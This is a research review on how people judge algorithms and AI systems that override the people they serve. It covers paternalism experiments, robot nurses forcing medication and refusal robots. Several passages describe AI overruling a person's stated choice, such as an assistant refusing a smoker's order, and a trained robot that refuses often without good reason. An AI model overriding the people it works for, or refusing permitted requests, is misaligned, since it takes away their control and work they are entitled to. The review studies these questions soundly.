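Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, trace part of the objection to people's belief that algorithms are maximizers. On this view, an algorithm has a goal fixed in advance, such as the lowest cost or the most lives saved, estimates how well each option would serve that goal, and picks the one with the best expected score. Whether an option involves lying, breaking a promise or hurting someone matters only if it affects the score. The matching moral theory is called consequentialism, and its best-known form, utilitarianism, makes everyone's total well-being the goal.

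In the first study, 707 people each considered one of seven decisions made by a health insurer, such as whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They rated how likely an employee and an algorithm would be to decide by, for example, "considering data alone". The algorithm scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was similar for all seven decisions.

In the second study, 706 people rated how likely they would be to leave the insurer if it replaced an employee with an algorithm. The average was 1.81 out of 5 when the algorithm would choose who receives advertisements and 3.38 when it would decide whether to cover a medicine. Across the seven decisions, the more participants thought a decision involved right and wrong, the stronger their intention to leave (a correlation of 0.93). Among individuals, the correlation was 0.42. Participants also reported being more likely to leave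 when they thought maximizing was the wrong way to make the decision.

Those are correlations, and people who dislike an insurer's plan may dislike everything about it. The last experiment provides better evidence. In it, people also objected to human employees when the company had trained them to decide by maximizing outcomes. So part of the apparent objection to machines is an objection to a method that people expect machines to use.

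Dietvorst and Bartels argue that people would object to a health insurer that maximizes even if its goal were a noble one, such as human welfare, and not the profit that customers may have in mind. People's own priorities change with the details of a case, whereas a maximizer always pursues the same goal and may break a moral rule to reach it.

Myers and Everett tested something close to the noble version, with no company or profit involved. In their first study, 1,008 people in Britain read moral dilemmas along with advice from a human or an AI. In one dilemma, enemy soldiers will find a group of people in hiding unless someone smothers a crying baby. In another, poisonous gas will kill several people unless someone redirects it into a room with one person in it. The adviser either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong.

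Seventy percent of participants would have made the sacrifice themselves when the death was a side effect, as in the gas dilemma. Only 42 percent would have done so when the death was the means of saving the others, as in the baby dilemma, and 46 percent would have refused. Participants' trust in the advisers followed the same pattern. But when Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, participants placed more trust in the adviser who advised against killing in both kinds of dilemma. The loss of trust from giving utilitarian advice did not differ reliably between human and AI advisers. However, people trust AI advisers less to begin with and expect them to give utilitarian advice more often.

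PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which participants credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency in grave situations, particularly when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. People can presumably be impressed by an adviser's reasoning without wanting to depend on it.

This is awkward for any AI meant to bring about an idealized good, because it would have to weigh some people's wishes against others' and would look much like a maximizer to outsiders. Yudkowsky's plan even lets a minority's firm preference offset a majority's muddled one. But in principle such an AI need not be utilitarian. If people, on reflection, would still want nobody smothered for the greater good, the AI would have to respect that. The questionnaire items about maximizing "regardless of all other considerations" don't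 describe a system that tries to account for everything people care about.

The public would have trouble telling the difference, though. People would expect the system to be a maximizer, and the first time it accepted a harm to one person for the sake of many, they would think they had been right. They would have little else to judge it by if, as Yudkowsky prefers, the system did not show people its reasoning.

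Earlier research on human decision-makers, which Myers and Everett review, found that people distrusted a utilitarian less if the person had found the decision very difficult or seemed predictable. They also trusted someone who respected the wishes of the people involved more than someone who always followed the rules. Nobody knows whether people would give a machine the same credit for finding a decision difficult, and a machine that overrides a stated choice is hardly respecting that person's present wishes.

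### What an AI acting on idealized values would have and lack

The table puts these influences in order, from the best supported to the least.

| What raises acceptance | State of the evidence | Would the AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better results | Strong: repeated experiments, one with real money | Perhaps, but nobody could easily check |
| A final say for the person affected | Strong for imagined decisions, absent with £1 at stake | Not when it overrides |
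| Reasoning that doesn't sacrifice people for a total | Fairly good: large samples, imagined cases | Possibly, against expectations |
| Applying rules that people have already agreed | Moderate: one team, mostly small effects | Mostly not |
| Familiarity | Weak: surveys and one puzzling intervention | Not at first |
| Impartiality | Weak: the risk of bias didn't change choices | Yes, if people trusted its makers |

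Impartiality ranks last among the causes of acceptance, though people often mention it. They might give an AI some credit for impartiality because it has no salary to protect, but the company or government that built it would have its own interests.

The finding in the first row is hard to apply to idealized preferences. Participants accepted algorithms with better results because researchers had told them the results, as a rate of return or a percentage match. Idealized preferences can't be observed, so there is no comparable success rate to report. Short-distance predictions are a partial exception, since someone can ask the smoker the next morning whether she is glad. Long-distance predictions can't be checked this way because the person who could confirm them doesn't exist yet. The kidney-exchange results suggest that using such a system without evidence that it works could make people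 warier of it.

The second row is a matter of definition. An AI that only tells people what it thinks they would want on reflection, and leaves them the final say, is giving advice. Once it overrides someone, it no longer has the advantage of leaving that person the final say.

A designer might do more about the fourth row by publishing the procedure and getting people to agree to it, so that they could see the machine as carrying out a rule. The Hamburg students disliked inconsistent decisions, which suggests that a consistent procedure would help. But working out what someone would want if they were wiser takes a lot of judgment, even when people know the procedure well, and participants preferred Everett for the part of the job that required judgment.

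## How much overriding do people accept from other people?

Most people are reluctant to overrule another adult, even one who is making a mistake. Some of the resistance to machines that overrule people may therefore be resistance to anyone overruling them. Economists have measured this reluctance in experiments with real money, and their results give a baseline for judging the reaction to machines.

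### Correcting a mistake or taking away the choice

In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) gave 8,004 Americans the chance to intervene in a stranger's decision. A survey company recruited these participants, called spectators, to match the adult population in gender, age, education, income and region. The stranger was an online worker choosing between a certain bonus of $4 and a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The worker preferred the gamble because they had the wrong odds, but would have preferred the $4 if they had known the right ones. The spectators knew this, and one in five of their decisions took effect.

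Half of the spectators could make a soft intervention, which told the stranger the true odds and left the choice open. The other half could make a hard intervention, which gave the stranger the $4 without a choice. About 87 percent of the first group gave the stranger the odds, but only about 32 percent of the second group imposed the $4. Both interventions led to the $4, and doing nothing led to the gamble, so spectators who cared only about the result should have been equally willing to make either one.

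The spectators who could impose the $4 could not tell the stranger the odds instead. Two-thirds of them let the stranger go ahead with a choice that the stranger would have rejected if properly informed, even though the researchers had measured that informed preference and told them what it was. It made little difference whether the stranger had miscalculated the odds or received false information, and Republicans behaved much like other spectators.

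In January 2020 the researchers repeated the experiment with 6,033 new spectators and found similar rates, with 82.5 percent giving the odds and 35.4 percent imposing the $4. They also added a group of spectators who had to choose one of the two bonuses for the stranger, and 69.8 percent of them chose the $4. The other 30.2 percent chose the gamble, even though they knew the stranger would have preferred the $4 if properly informed. The gamble paid $5 on average, so some of them may have thought the stranger was too cautious.

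Bartling and colleagues used these three percentages to estimate how many people hold each view. They assumed that people would never intervene when they thought it would be bad for both the stranger's welfare and freedom, and would always intervene when it would improve the stranger's welfare without reducing freedom.

| What the spectator would do | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impose the $4 | Observed directly | 35.4% |
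| Give the odds but not impose the $4, while thinking the $4 better | 69.8 − 35.4 | 34.4% |
| Give the odds, while thinking the gamble better | 82.5 − 69.8 | 12.7% |
| Not even give the odds | 100 − 82.5 | 17.5% |

*Libertarian paternalists* are people who want to help a stranger choose well but won't choose for the stranger. They are only about a third of the sample, but without them there would be no majority for giving information or against imposing the $4.

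The table also shows that people refused to impose the $4 for different reasons. Of the 64.6 percent who refused, a little over half thought the $4 was better for the stranger but held back anyway, presumably out of respect for the stranger's freedom. The others thought the gamble was better, so they had no reason to impose the $4. This estimate depends on the researchers' assumptions. For example, someone who kept quiet about the odds because they thought a stranger's bonus was none of their business would count as preferring the gamble.

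### Imposing one's own patience

The stranger with the wrong odds was making a factual error. Many real overrides, including the refusal of a smoker's cigarettes, concern people who know the facts and want something that others think they shouldn't. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied a case of this kind with 303 choice architects in a laboratory in Cologne. Each architect saw several menus of three options and decided which of them a future participant, the chooser, could have. Every option combined a payment on the day with a payment six months later. In one menu, the options were:

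| Option | Today | In six months | Total | Architects who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 | 5.3% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | €11 | 14.5% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 | 31.4% |

A chooser who takes the least patient option instead of the most patient one gets €4 today and gives up €13 in six months. A loan on those terms would charge 225 percent interest for half a year. If the architect removes the €4 option, a chooser who likes that option best and the middle one second best receives €2 today and €9 later, which is €5 more in total but €2 less today. She may be grateful in six months if she wanted the €4 on a whim, but the architect has not helped her if she needed it for a train ticket home.

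The architects' pay didn't depend on what they removed. They could also advise the chooser without removing anything, by writing a message or marking an option as one to avoid, so an architect who removed an option had decided that advice wasn't enough. Across the main menus, architects removed the least patient option about a third of the time, and they removed impatient options more often when impatience cost the chooser more. About 45 percent of the architects set a minimum level of patience in at least one menu, and 38 percent never removed anything.

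The other 62 percent removed an option at least once. That is a higher share than among Bartling's Americans, but it may not mean the Germans were more willing to overrule people, because each architect had several opportunities and each spectator only one. Removing one option of three is also a milder step than taking away the whole choice. The choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one that remained. They had little opportunity to object, which may have made it easier for architects to remove options than it would be face to face.

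Most of the architects seem to have meant well. When they removed options, they judged the smaller menu better for the chooser 65 percent of the time and worse 26 percent of the time. One wrote of wanting to protect the chooser "from himself". Another, who removed nothing, refused to dictate anyone's choice despite having "a strong opinion".

Economists often justify such restrictions as protection against *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. If that were the architects' reason, they should restrict less when no reward is immediate. Ambuehl and colleagues tested this by delaying all the payments in some menus by a week. The architects chose a little more patiently for themselves from these menus and expected choosers to do the same, but they removed options at least as often as before. They apparently disapproved of impatience even when present bias wasn't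 the cause.

Choice architects took some account of what the chooser wanted. In one part of the experiment, they knew whether the chooser claimed to be patient or impatient, and whether the chooser was happy about it or often regretted decisions. They were stricter with impatient choosers who had regrets than with those who were content, and the largest same-day payment they allowed was about €0.31 lower on average. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) found that choice architects intervened over 60 percent less often when choosers had full information.

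Architects usually knew much less than this about the chooser, so they had to rely on something else. Ambuehl and colleagues compare two possibilities. Under *mistakes-projective* paternalism, architects assume that other people share their weaknesses. An architect who always takes money early and wishes she didn't might remove the early payments to stop others from doing the same. If this were common, impatient architects would impose the most patience. Under *ideals-projective* paternalism, architects treat their own preferences as right for other people, so patient architects would impose the most patience.

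To find out which was happening, the researchers had the architects make choices for themselves a few days before the laboratory session, such as between €8 on the day of the experiment and €10 several months later. The more patient architects imposed more patience on others, and they believed more strongly that restrictions did choosers good. Ambuehl and colleagues therefore conclude that people who intervene are trying to bring others' choices into line with their own aspirations. Similarly, outside the experiment, lighter drinkers were more in favor than heavier drinkers of raising alcohol taxes in a neighboring country, where neither group would pay them.

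The architects also overestimated how much other people resembled them. Patient architects expected choosers to be patient, so they thought a strict minimum would affect few people. They set stricter limits than impatient architects did but expected to overrule choosers about as often. A patient architect would therefore tend to overrule more people than she intended.

An architect who projects her ideals onto a chooser may wrongly guess that the chooser shares them, or she may know that the chooser doesn't and think her own are better. Brütt and Ernst (2025), in *Far from free*, used the same menus, in pounds, to separate an architect's own preferences from her beliefs about the chooser's. Their 600 architects, a representative sample of Americans, each made decisions for one person very similar to them in characteristics such as religion, age and politics, and for one very different.

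The architects restricted both people about equally often. Their restrictions on the similar person more closely followed what they believed that person wanted, while their restrictions on the dissimilar person were closer to the architects' own preferences. They were also less likely to think they had made the dissimilar person better off.

### On the receiving end

People can resent an intervention even when it only steers them toward something they would have chosen. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People’s Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked 1,117 students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine working for a firm with an attractive savings plan. Some students chose whether to join an arrangement that would put 8 percent of their salary into the plan each month until they cancelled. Others read that the government had required employers to enrol everyone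 in it, and decided whether to leave.

| Country | Would join with no government involvement | Would stay when the government made it the default |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 74% | 42–55% |
| Israel | 79% | 68–70% |
| United States | 78% | 60–65% |

The ranges cover two groups of students, who gave their opinion of the policy either before or after deciding whether to stay. In every country, the arrangement was less popular when the government had made it the default. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that some students were reacting against the pressure. This is an inference from group averages, because each student answered only one version. Leaving an imaginary plan takes no effort, whereas real employees have to fill in a form and often don't bother. An earlier study by Loewenstein and colleagues found that people behaved no differently when they knew about a default, so the size of the reaction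 in real life is uncertain.

Disagreement with the goal explains little of the hostility. In another of Arad and Rubinstein's experiments, the government required workplace cafeterias to play background music that would unconsciously lead people to eat less unhealthy food. Between 31 and 45 percent of students disliked the policy, depending on the country, though at most 4 percent disagreed with its aim. Hardly anyone minded green labels on healthy dishes, and a majority preferred the labels even when the music would work better. The students who disliked the music mostly worried about manipulation or about what the government might try next. Many of those who accepted it had the same worries.

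Israeli and American students objected less when employers chose the music than when the government required it, while German students objected about equally to both.

People are more welcoming of guidance when they face a hard decision and don't know what to do. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 participants. In the first, participants imagined choosing between two medical procedures with different risks, neither clearly better, and asking their doctor what to do. One doctor recommended a procedure, while the other said the choice was the patient's and gave no recommendation. On seven-point scales, participants rated the doctor who made a recommendation as more helpful (4.58 against 4.04), more competent (5.08 against 4.68) and just as ethical.

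In a later experiment, participants read about both doctors, and 67.5 percent chose the one who made a recommendation. But when Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 physicians which approach patients would prefer, the physicians were split about evenly.

Kassirer and colleagues call the recommendation paternalistic, but it is a soft intervention, and it doesn't contradict a stated choice, because these patients hadn't made one. They are careful not to claim that people want doctors to decide for them. Participants preferred a recommendation only when they found the decision difficult, so the results have little bearing on someone who has already decided, such as the woman ordering cigarettes, who also didn't ask for an opinion.

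*Paternalistic Interventions* (Bartling and Srinivasan, 2025) comes closest to asking people how they feel about being overruled. American participants chose between two bonuses. The researchers had made one bonus hard to read, so participants could easily pick the smaller one by mistake. A choice architect could then intervene. In the soft version, the architect told the chooser which bonus was larger and let them choose again. In the hard version, the architect cancelled the choice and selected the larger bonus for them. Before learning what the architect had decided, choosers said whether they wanted the intervention.

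More choosers wanted information than wanted the architect to choose for them, which matches what people are willing to do to others. Choosers who thought they were likely to make mistakes were more willing to accept help.

Consent also made a difference. Bartling and Srinivasan gave some choosers the right to block the intervention, while others could only express a preference that the architect could ignore. Choosers with the right to refuse said yes more often. Both groups stood to gain the same bonus, so people apparently minded help less when nobody could force it on them. In written explanations, participants described a drawback to being helped that related to their autonomy, even though the help could only earn them money.

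### What any overrider should expect

About a third of Bartling's spectators were willing to cancel someone's mistaken choice and impose a better one. If a poll found that only a third of Americans would let an AI do the same, the result might not reflect distrust of AI in particular. The comparison is loose, though, because people may approve of interventions they wouldn't want to carry out themselves.

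Of the 69.8 percent of spectators who thought the $4 was better for the stranger, about half (35.4 percent of all spectators) would have imposed it. So even if an overrider could convince everyone that it knew what was best, opinion on whether it should override would still be split about evenly, assuming the people it convinced behaved like those who already agreed.

People also have good reason to suspect that an overrider is applying its own standard when it claims to apply theirs. A machine has no savings habits to project onto users, but its designers do, and most of them have never met the users. If the designers behave like Brütt and Ernst's architects, they will rely most on their own preferences when the users are least like them.

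People will probably resist being overridden less if they are asked first. The smoker who tells her assistant to refuse any later order has recognized that she may slip and has agreed to the refusal. In Bartling and Srinivasan's experiment, both recognizing a possible mistake and agreeing to the intervention made people more willing to accept it. The smoker may still be angry when the assistant refuses, but she would probably be angrier if it had decided to refuse on its own.

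The right human comparison depends on the machine. People react differently to governments and employers, so a company's shopping assistant should probably be compared with a shop employee who refuses a sale, and an AI that enforces public rules with an official. All of these experiments concern interventions for a person's own good. People may be much more willing to overrule someone who is about to harm a third party, so the smoker's assistant might face less opposition if it refused because of her son's asthma.

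## How do people judge a machine that overrules the person it serves?

Very few experiments have examined machines that override the wishes of the person they are supposed to help. The fullest set is about forced medication. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) describe interviews with 30 residents of Finnish care homes and four main experiments. They report a total of 2,150 participants in the experiments, though the samples they analyzed add up to 1,883.

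The story is set in 2035, when a patient in compulsory treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told Lena, an experienced nurse, that the patient must take it, but she knows it is not absolutely necessary. She either obeys and forces the patient to take it, or defies the physician and leaves the patient unmedicated. Some participants read the same story with a nursing robot in Lena's place, which consults a database instead of relying on experience. The forced dose is a paternalistic override and a hard intervention. The two nurses and two endings give the four versions needed to distinguish dislike of the machine from dislike of overruling the patient.

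Participants rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten statements, such as that it was morally right, necessary or inhumane (reverse-scored). The ratings measure approval of the act, so they are only indirect evidence of perceived legitimacy.

The first experiment involved 135 visitors to a public library in Espoo. The robot nurse scored 0.97 points lower than the human nurse for forcing the drug on the patient, but the two scored about the same for respecting the patient's refusal.

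Laakasuo and colleagues show the average ratings only as points on a graph, but their published statistics allow an estimate of how much approval each nurse lost by overruling the patient. The calculation uses F, a test statistic that rises with the size of an effect and the number of participants. With groups of equal size,

effect = 2 × s × √(F / N)

where s is the standard deviation of ratings within a group and N is the number of participants. In Espoo, s was about 1.23. The F for forcing the drug, compared with respecting the refusal, was 9.51, which means an average loss of about 0.65 points across both nurses. The F for the difference between the nurses was 4.93, which puts the robot's loss about 0.47 above that average and the human's about 0.47 below it.

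| Experiment | People analyzed | Human's loss from forcing the drug | Robot's loss from forcing the drug | Gap between robot and human when both force it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 135 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.97 |
| Nurse's competence varied | 981 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Patient's fate varied | 267 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Human or AI physician | 500 | 0.5 | 1.6 | about 0.7 |

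(For the last experiment the paper prints a gap of 1.44. That is probably the sum of two gaps, one under each kind of physician, because a single gap of that size would require ratings twice as spread out as in the other experiments.)

The robot nurse lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points for overruling the patient, while the human nurse lost half a point at most. These experiments are the best evidence that people have a special objection to a machine overruling someone, because without it both nurses would have lost the same amount.

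The objection is still a matter of degree. Ratings of forced medication by a human nurse and by a robot differed by less than a point on a seven-point scale. The University of Helsinki's press release, *Can robots have morals?*, overstated the difference when it announced that people accept forced medication by a human nurse and find it unacceptable from a robot.

### Competence, bad luck and the source of the order

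The second experiment tested whether people object because they expect a robot to be bad at nursing. A good work record did almost nothing to close the gap between the robot's ratings and the human's. Some participants read that the nurse worked with great precision and that colleagues praised the nurse's work, while others read that the nurse made constant mistakes. When both nurses forced the drug, people rated the robot 0.58 points lower than the human if the nurses were competent and 0.68 points lower if they weren't.

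Competence did change what participants wanted from the human nurse. They preferred an incompetent human nurse to follow orders, by 0.35 points, and a competent one to respect the patient's refusal. They preferred the robot to leave the patient alone whether or not it was competent. The pattern was similar in an additional experiment with 403 people recruited through Finnish student unions, which varied whether colleagues liked or disliked the nurse. Participants wanted an unpopular human nurse to follow orders, but the robot's reputation made no detectable difference.

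In the third experiment, the patient either stayed the same overnight or died of a sudden illness. Nothing in the story connected the death to the nurse, yet it lowered approval of whatever the nurse had done. The robot that forced the drug scored lower than the human who did so in both cases. The medicine didn't save the patient in any version, so the experiment doesn't show how much a visible benefit would have helped. Bigman and Gray's surgery story suggests it might not help much, since HealthComp scored lower than the doctor even after saving the child.

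The fourth experiment varied whether the physician who gave the order was a human or an AI. Participants approved more of a nurse who defied an AI physician than of one who defied a human physician, and they approved most when the nurse was a robot too. They did not judge the forced dose more harshly when both the physician and the nurse were machines.

### Disobeying the doctor and overruling the patient

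The robot in this story must override either the physician's order, by leaving the patient alone, or the patient's refusal, by obeying the order. Participants approved of the disobedient robot about as much as they did of the disobedient human. The statistics for the fourth experiment imply that approval was roughly 0.4 points higher for the robot, although Laakasuo and colleagues report no reliable difference.

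People welcomed a robot's disobedience on moral grounds when it protected the stated choice of the person who would have to swallow the drug, so they don't simply want machines to obey. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of abstract moral principles, such as valuing personal autonomy, but this goes beyond their evidence. They tested only one principle, and following it meant doing what the patient asked. It would be useful to test a robot that defies a physician by giving a drug that the physician has cancelled and the patient doesn't want. If people value principled disobedience for its own sake, they should give this robot some credit for trying to protect the patient's health. That would be surprising, given how they judged the robot that had orders to force the drug.

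A weakness of the design is that respecting the refusal always means disobeying the physician. People may disapprove of the human nurse almost as much for insubordination as for forcing the drug, in which case the small losses in the table come from two objections that nearly cancel out. A military study by Malle and colleagues (2019), whose work Laakasuo and colleagues review, gives some support for this. It described an order to launch a missile that could harm innocent bystanders. People blamed a human pilot more for disobeying the order than for carrying it out, but blamed an AI drone equally for either.

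If orders excuse a human more than they excuse a machine, they explain part of the gap between the nurses, and that gap would shrink when nobody has given an order. A shop employee who refuses on his own initiative to sell the smoker her cigarettes can't say that a physician told him to, so people might judge him almost as harshly as they would judge her assistant.

The wording also differs slightly between the nurses. Lena "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" that one course is better, which may make it seem cold. But the robot calculates in both endings, and people judge it less favorably than the human nurse in only one, so the verb can't be the whole explanation.

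### What care-home residents minded

Between October 2017 and June 2018, an anthropologist interviewed residents aged 69 to 97 at nine care homes in southern Finland and read them the story in which the robot nurse forces the drug on the patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many focused on this so much that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most of their daily activities felt more threatened than those who needed the most care, a few of whom supposed they would get used to anything.

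The anthropologist then asked how they would feel about a human nurse doing the same thing. Some thought it would be worse, because a human would know she was violating the patient's wishes. Many others thought a human could at least explain herself, or go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. An 85-year-old man said he would trust another person more because they are "a mammal like me".

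Residents also had trouble deciding whom to hold responsible. Two-thirds named the supervising doctor or whoever had programmed the robot, and insisted that the robot itself was not responsible. When they imagined the nurse as human, about half held her responsible. If a robot overrules a patient, the patient may therefore have nobody in the room to argue with or blame.

Thirty interviews in one country can't establish how common these views are, and every resident heard about the robot first. But the residents could plausibly become the patient, and they seem to have imagined themselves in that position, while participants in the experiments judged a nurse from outside. People who imagine being given the forced dose may care more about losing the choice than about who takes it away.

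### Insisting, recommending and informing

A robot that doesn't use force may not provoke the same objection. In *Ethics 4.0* (2023), Soares and colleagues gave an adapted version of the Finnish story to 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. Lena, again either a nurse or a robot, looks after Mrs. M. at home. Mrs. M., who is physically ill but of sound mind, refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then says either that she respects the decision or that she doesn't accept it and Mrs. M. must take the medicine.

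Both teams found that people consider it more acceptable for a carer to respect the patient's refusal than to overrule it. In the study by Soares and colleagues, moral acceptability averaged 5.16 out of 7 for the carer who respected the refusal and 4.54 for the carer who overruled it. But that study found no reliable difference between the human and the robot. The robot's average for overruling Mrs. M. was also 4.54, so the human's must have been almost identical. The sample was large enough to detect a gap the size of the Finnish ones.

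Several differences between the stories could explain this:

- In the Finnish story the nurse physically forces the drug on the patient, while here Lena only insists, and the story stops before anyone learns whether Mrs. M. gives in.
- Mrs. M. gets an explanation, which is what many of the care-home residents thought a robot couldn't provide.
- No physician gives an order for Lena to defy, so a human carer who respects the refusal isn't being insubordinate.
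- Both versions of Lena follow medical instructions from an AI system. The human carer is therefore partly an agent of a machine, which may have cost her the usual advantage.

The difference in force seems to matter most, but this is a guess, because nobody has yet tested the Finnish and Portuguese-language stories side by side with only the force changed. Vanderelst and Willems (2020), in a study cited by Laakasuo and colleagues, found that people generally reject a care robot's violations of autonomy, but that their ratings depend on the patient's condition and on whether the robot repeats its request or administers the medicine by force.

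Participants rated the insistent carer as much less warm than one who did not insist (3.39 against 4.88), but slightly more competent (5.14 against 4.83) and slightly more trustworthy (5.37 against 5.11). The difference in trust appeared only when Lena had talked about the benefits of the medicine. People can evidently think that a carer knows what is best for a patient, and even trust that carer, while disapproving of the decision to overrule the patient.

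They also held the human more responsible than the robot (4.44 versus 3.30), whichever decision Lena made. They approved of both equally, so holding a machine less responsible doesn't seem to make its decision less acceptable by itself.

Advice is a milder intervention still, and people do respond to it differently when it comes from a machine. Wiesenfeld and Nov (2026), in *Autonomy or Guidance*, asked laypeople about four ways of designing advice on health and finance. Two designs put good outcomes first, and two put the user's agency first, either by providing only information ("complete agency") or by adding a recommendation ("guided agency"). Participants consistently rejected the designs that restricted their autonomy, whether the adviser was a human expert or an AI. They preferred a human expert to include a recommendation, much like the patients in Kassirer and colleagues' experiments,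 but preferred an AI to provide only information.

This suggests that some people find even a soft intervention too much when it comes from a machine. But the preference may depend on how the machine presents itself. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov, who cite research finding that people were much more likely to follow advice from a human than from an AI, but that making the AI seem human nearly eliminated the difference. It also quotes their observation that many people keep using AI systems that make decisions for them, even though, when asked, they overwhelmingly prefer designs that preserve their agency.

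People who have just used an AI adviser don't seem to resent its opinions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a real donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding. The chatbots stated opinions and justified recommendations more often than the humans did, and participants rated them as more trustworthy and more sycophantic. Neither kind of adviser changed what people donated. The human advisers were not experts in the sense that Wiesenfeld and Nov's were, which may account for some of the contrast. People also have little reason to resent an opinion they can easily ignore.

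Handing over the decision is less popular than getting advice. In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 107 participants said they would choose an AI adviser if they played again, and 47 said they would choose an AI delegate that acted for them, although the delegate had produced the best results. Many of those who preferred the adviser mentioned trust and control. Participants had agreed to use the delegate, so this is a milder case than a machine overruling someone.

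### When the patient asks the machine to act

In the end-of-life experiments, people mostly rated robot doctors lower than human ones even when a dying patient had asked the doctor to act, which suggests that people care about more than protecting a stated choice. The University of Turku's press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025), overstates the results by reporting that the gap disappeared when the patient was awake and asked to die, for example by lethal injection. People still rated a robot reliably lower than a human when it gave a fatal dose of sedation at the patient's request.

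A patient's refusal seems enough to make people comfortable with a robot leaving the patient alone, but a patient's request doesn't always make them comfortable with a robot ending a life. The difference may be due to how serious the act is or how hard it is to reverse.

No simple rule predicts which of a machine's decisions people will rate lower. In the forced-medication story, the robot lost approval for the less popular decision, but in the story about the comatose patient, it lost approval for the more popular one, turning off life support. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is in some sense reversed, and that no existing theory predicts where a gap will appear.

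In an experiment with 1,089 people, a highly competent robot that turned off a comatose patient's life support got about as much approval as a highly competent human, whereas competence had barely narrowed the gap in the forced-medication experiments. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that this may be because the patient in a coma had expressed no wish, while the patient in the medication experiments was awake and refusing. If so, competence would reassure people about a machine's decision when nobody objects to it, but much less when the machine overrules someone.

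They also tested whether people approve more of a machine that can explain itself. Another 1,097 people read about an AI that turned off life support using either a method it could explain or one it couldn't. Being able to explain the method raised approval by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, as much as an increase of about 12 percentage points in the AI's accuracy would have. This effect is small, given how much the care-home residents seemed to care about explanations. But explaining how an algorithm works is different from telling a patient why she has to take a pill, and the patient in this story was unconscious.

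### Overruling one person to protect another

Overrides meant to protect other people have received even less attention. The drone study comes close, since an AI that refuses to launch a missile overrides its commander to protect bystanders. Malle and colleagues found that people blamed the AI less than a human pilot for refusing. Like the nursing robot, the AI spared people by disobeying an order that would have harmed them. Its refusal took some authority away from the commander but didn't interfere with his own life.

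In another story, two drunk people have caused an accident at sea, and a rescuer can save either them or a single innocent victim. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people judged a robot's decision as bad if it saved the two who were at fault, but didn't judge a human lifeguard more harshly for either choice. People apparently hold the robot to a stricter idea of who deserves help. But everyone in the story presumably wants to be saved, so the rescuer is deciding whom to prioritize more than overriding anyone's stated choice.

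*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study closer to everyday life. Participants read ten stories in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky command, in places such as hospitals, warehouses and offices. The robot complies, refuses out of concern for the people who might get hurt, or refuses and proposes a safer alternative. Participants rated the robot on qualities such as appropriateness, trust and blame. The study compares ways of refusing, but it doesn't include a human who refuses the same commands, so it can't show whether people object specifically to a machine refusing.

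In the same paper's simulations, a robot that obeyed every command scored 70 percent on a measure of unsafe behavior, robots following simple refusal rules scored about 25 percent, and a robot trained by trial and error scored 0.5 percent. But the trained robot refused nearly twice as often as the rule-following ones, and a smaller share of its refusals was justified (78 percent, against 86 to 91 percent). A machine that is very good at protecting third parties may therefore overrule many people who weren't going to hurt anyone.

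Only two teams, Laakasuo's and Soares's, appear to have compared how people judge a human and a machine that either respect or overrule a person's stated choice. Both used a story about a nurse called Lena and a patient who won't take a medicine. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for an override that protects someone else. For the smoker's assistant, such a study would need four stories, in which a shop employee or an AI either sells her the cigarettes or refuses because of her son's asthma.

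## Does it help if the machine acts on what the person would ideally want?

Acting on what the person would ideally want seems to help when the machine only makes a suggestion. There is less evidence about imposing that ideal on someone, and most of it comes from people deciding for other people. The question matters because an AI that acted on idealized preferences would apply the person's own standard, which ought to remove one reason to object. In contrast, the robot nurse that forced a drug on a patient applied a physician's standard, and the health insurer's algorithm applied the company's.

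### Recommending what people would ideally read

For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built a system that could recommend news articles based on either what people wanted to read or what they thought they should want to read. For example, someone might ideally want even-handed political reporting but still be drawn to sensational opinion pieces.

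The researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained random forests, programs that combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of ten articles from that person's read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42.

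In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants answered only the read-now and save-for-later questions, so the system inferred their ideals from patterns in other people's reports. It then recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each participant: the one with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or one picked at random. Both tailored recommendations did better than the random one on every measure. The same article often ranked first for both actual and ideal preferences, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 participants for whom the top articles differed.

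Participants rated the recommendation, then chose between reading that article and letting the researchers pick one of the ten at random. All the scales run to 7, except for the choice and the price. The values of d are calculated from the published t-statistics, using d ≈ 2t / √N for two groups of about equal size. A positive value favors the ideal recommendation.

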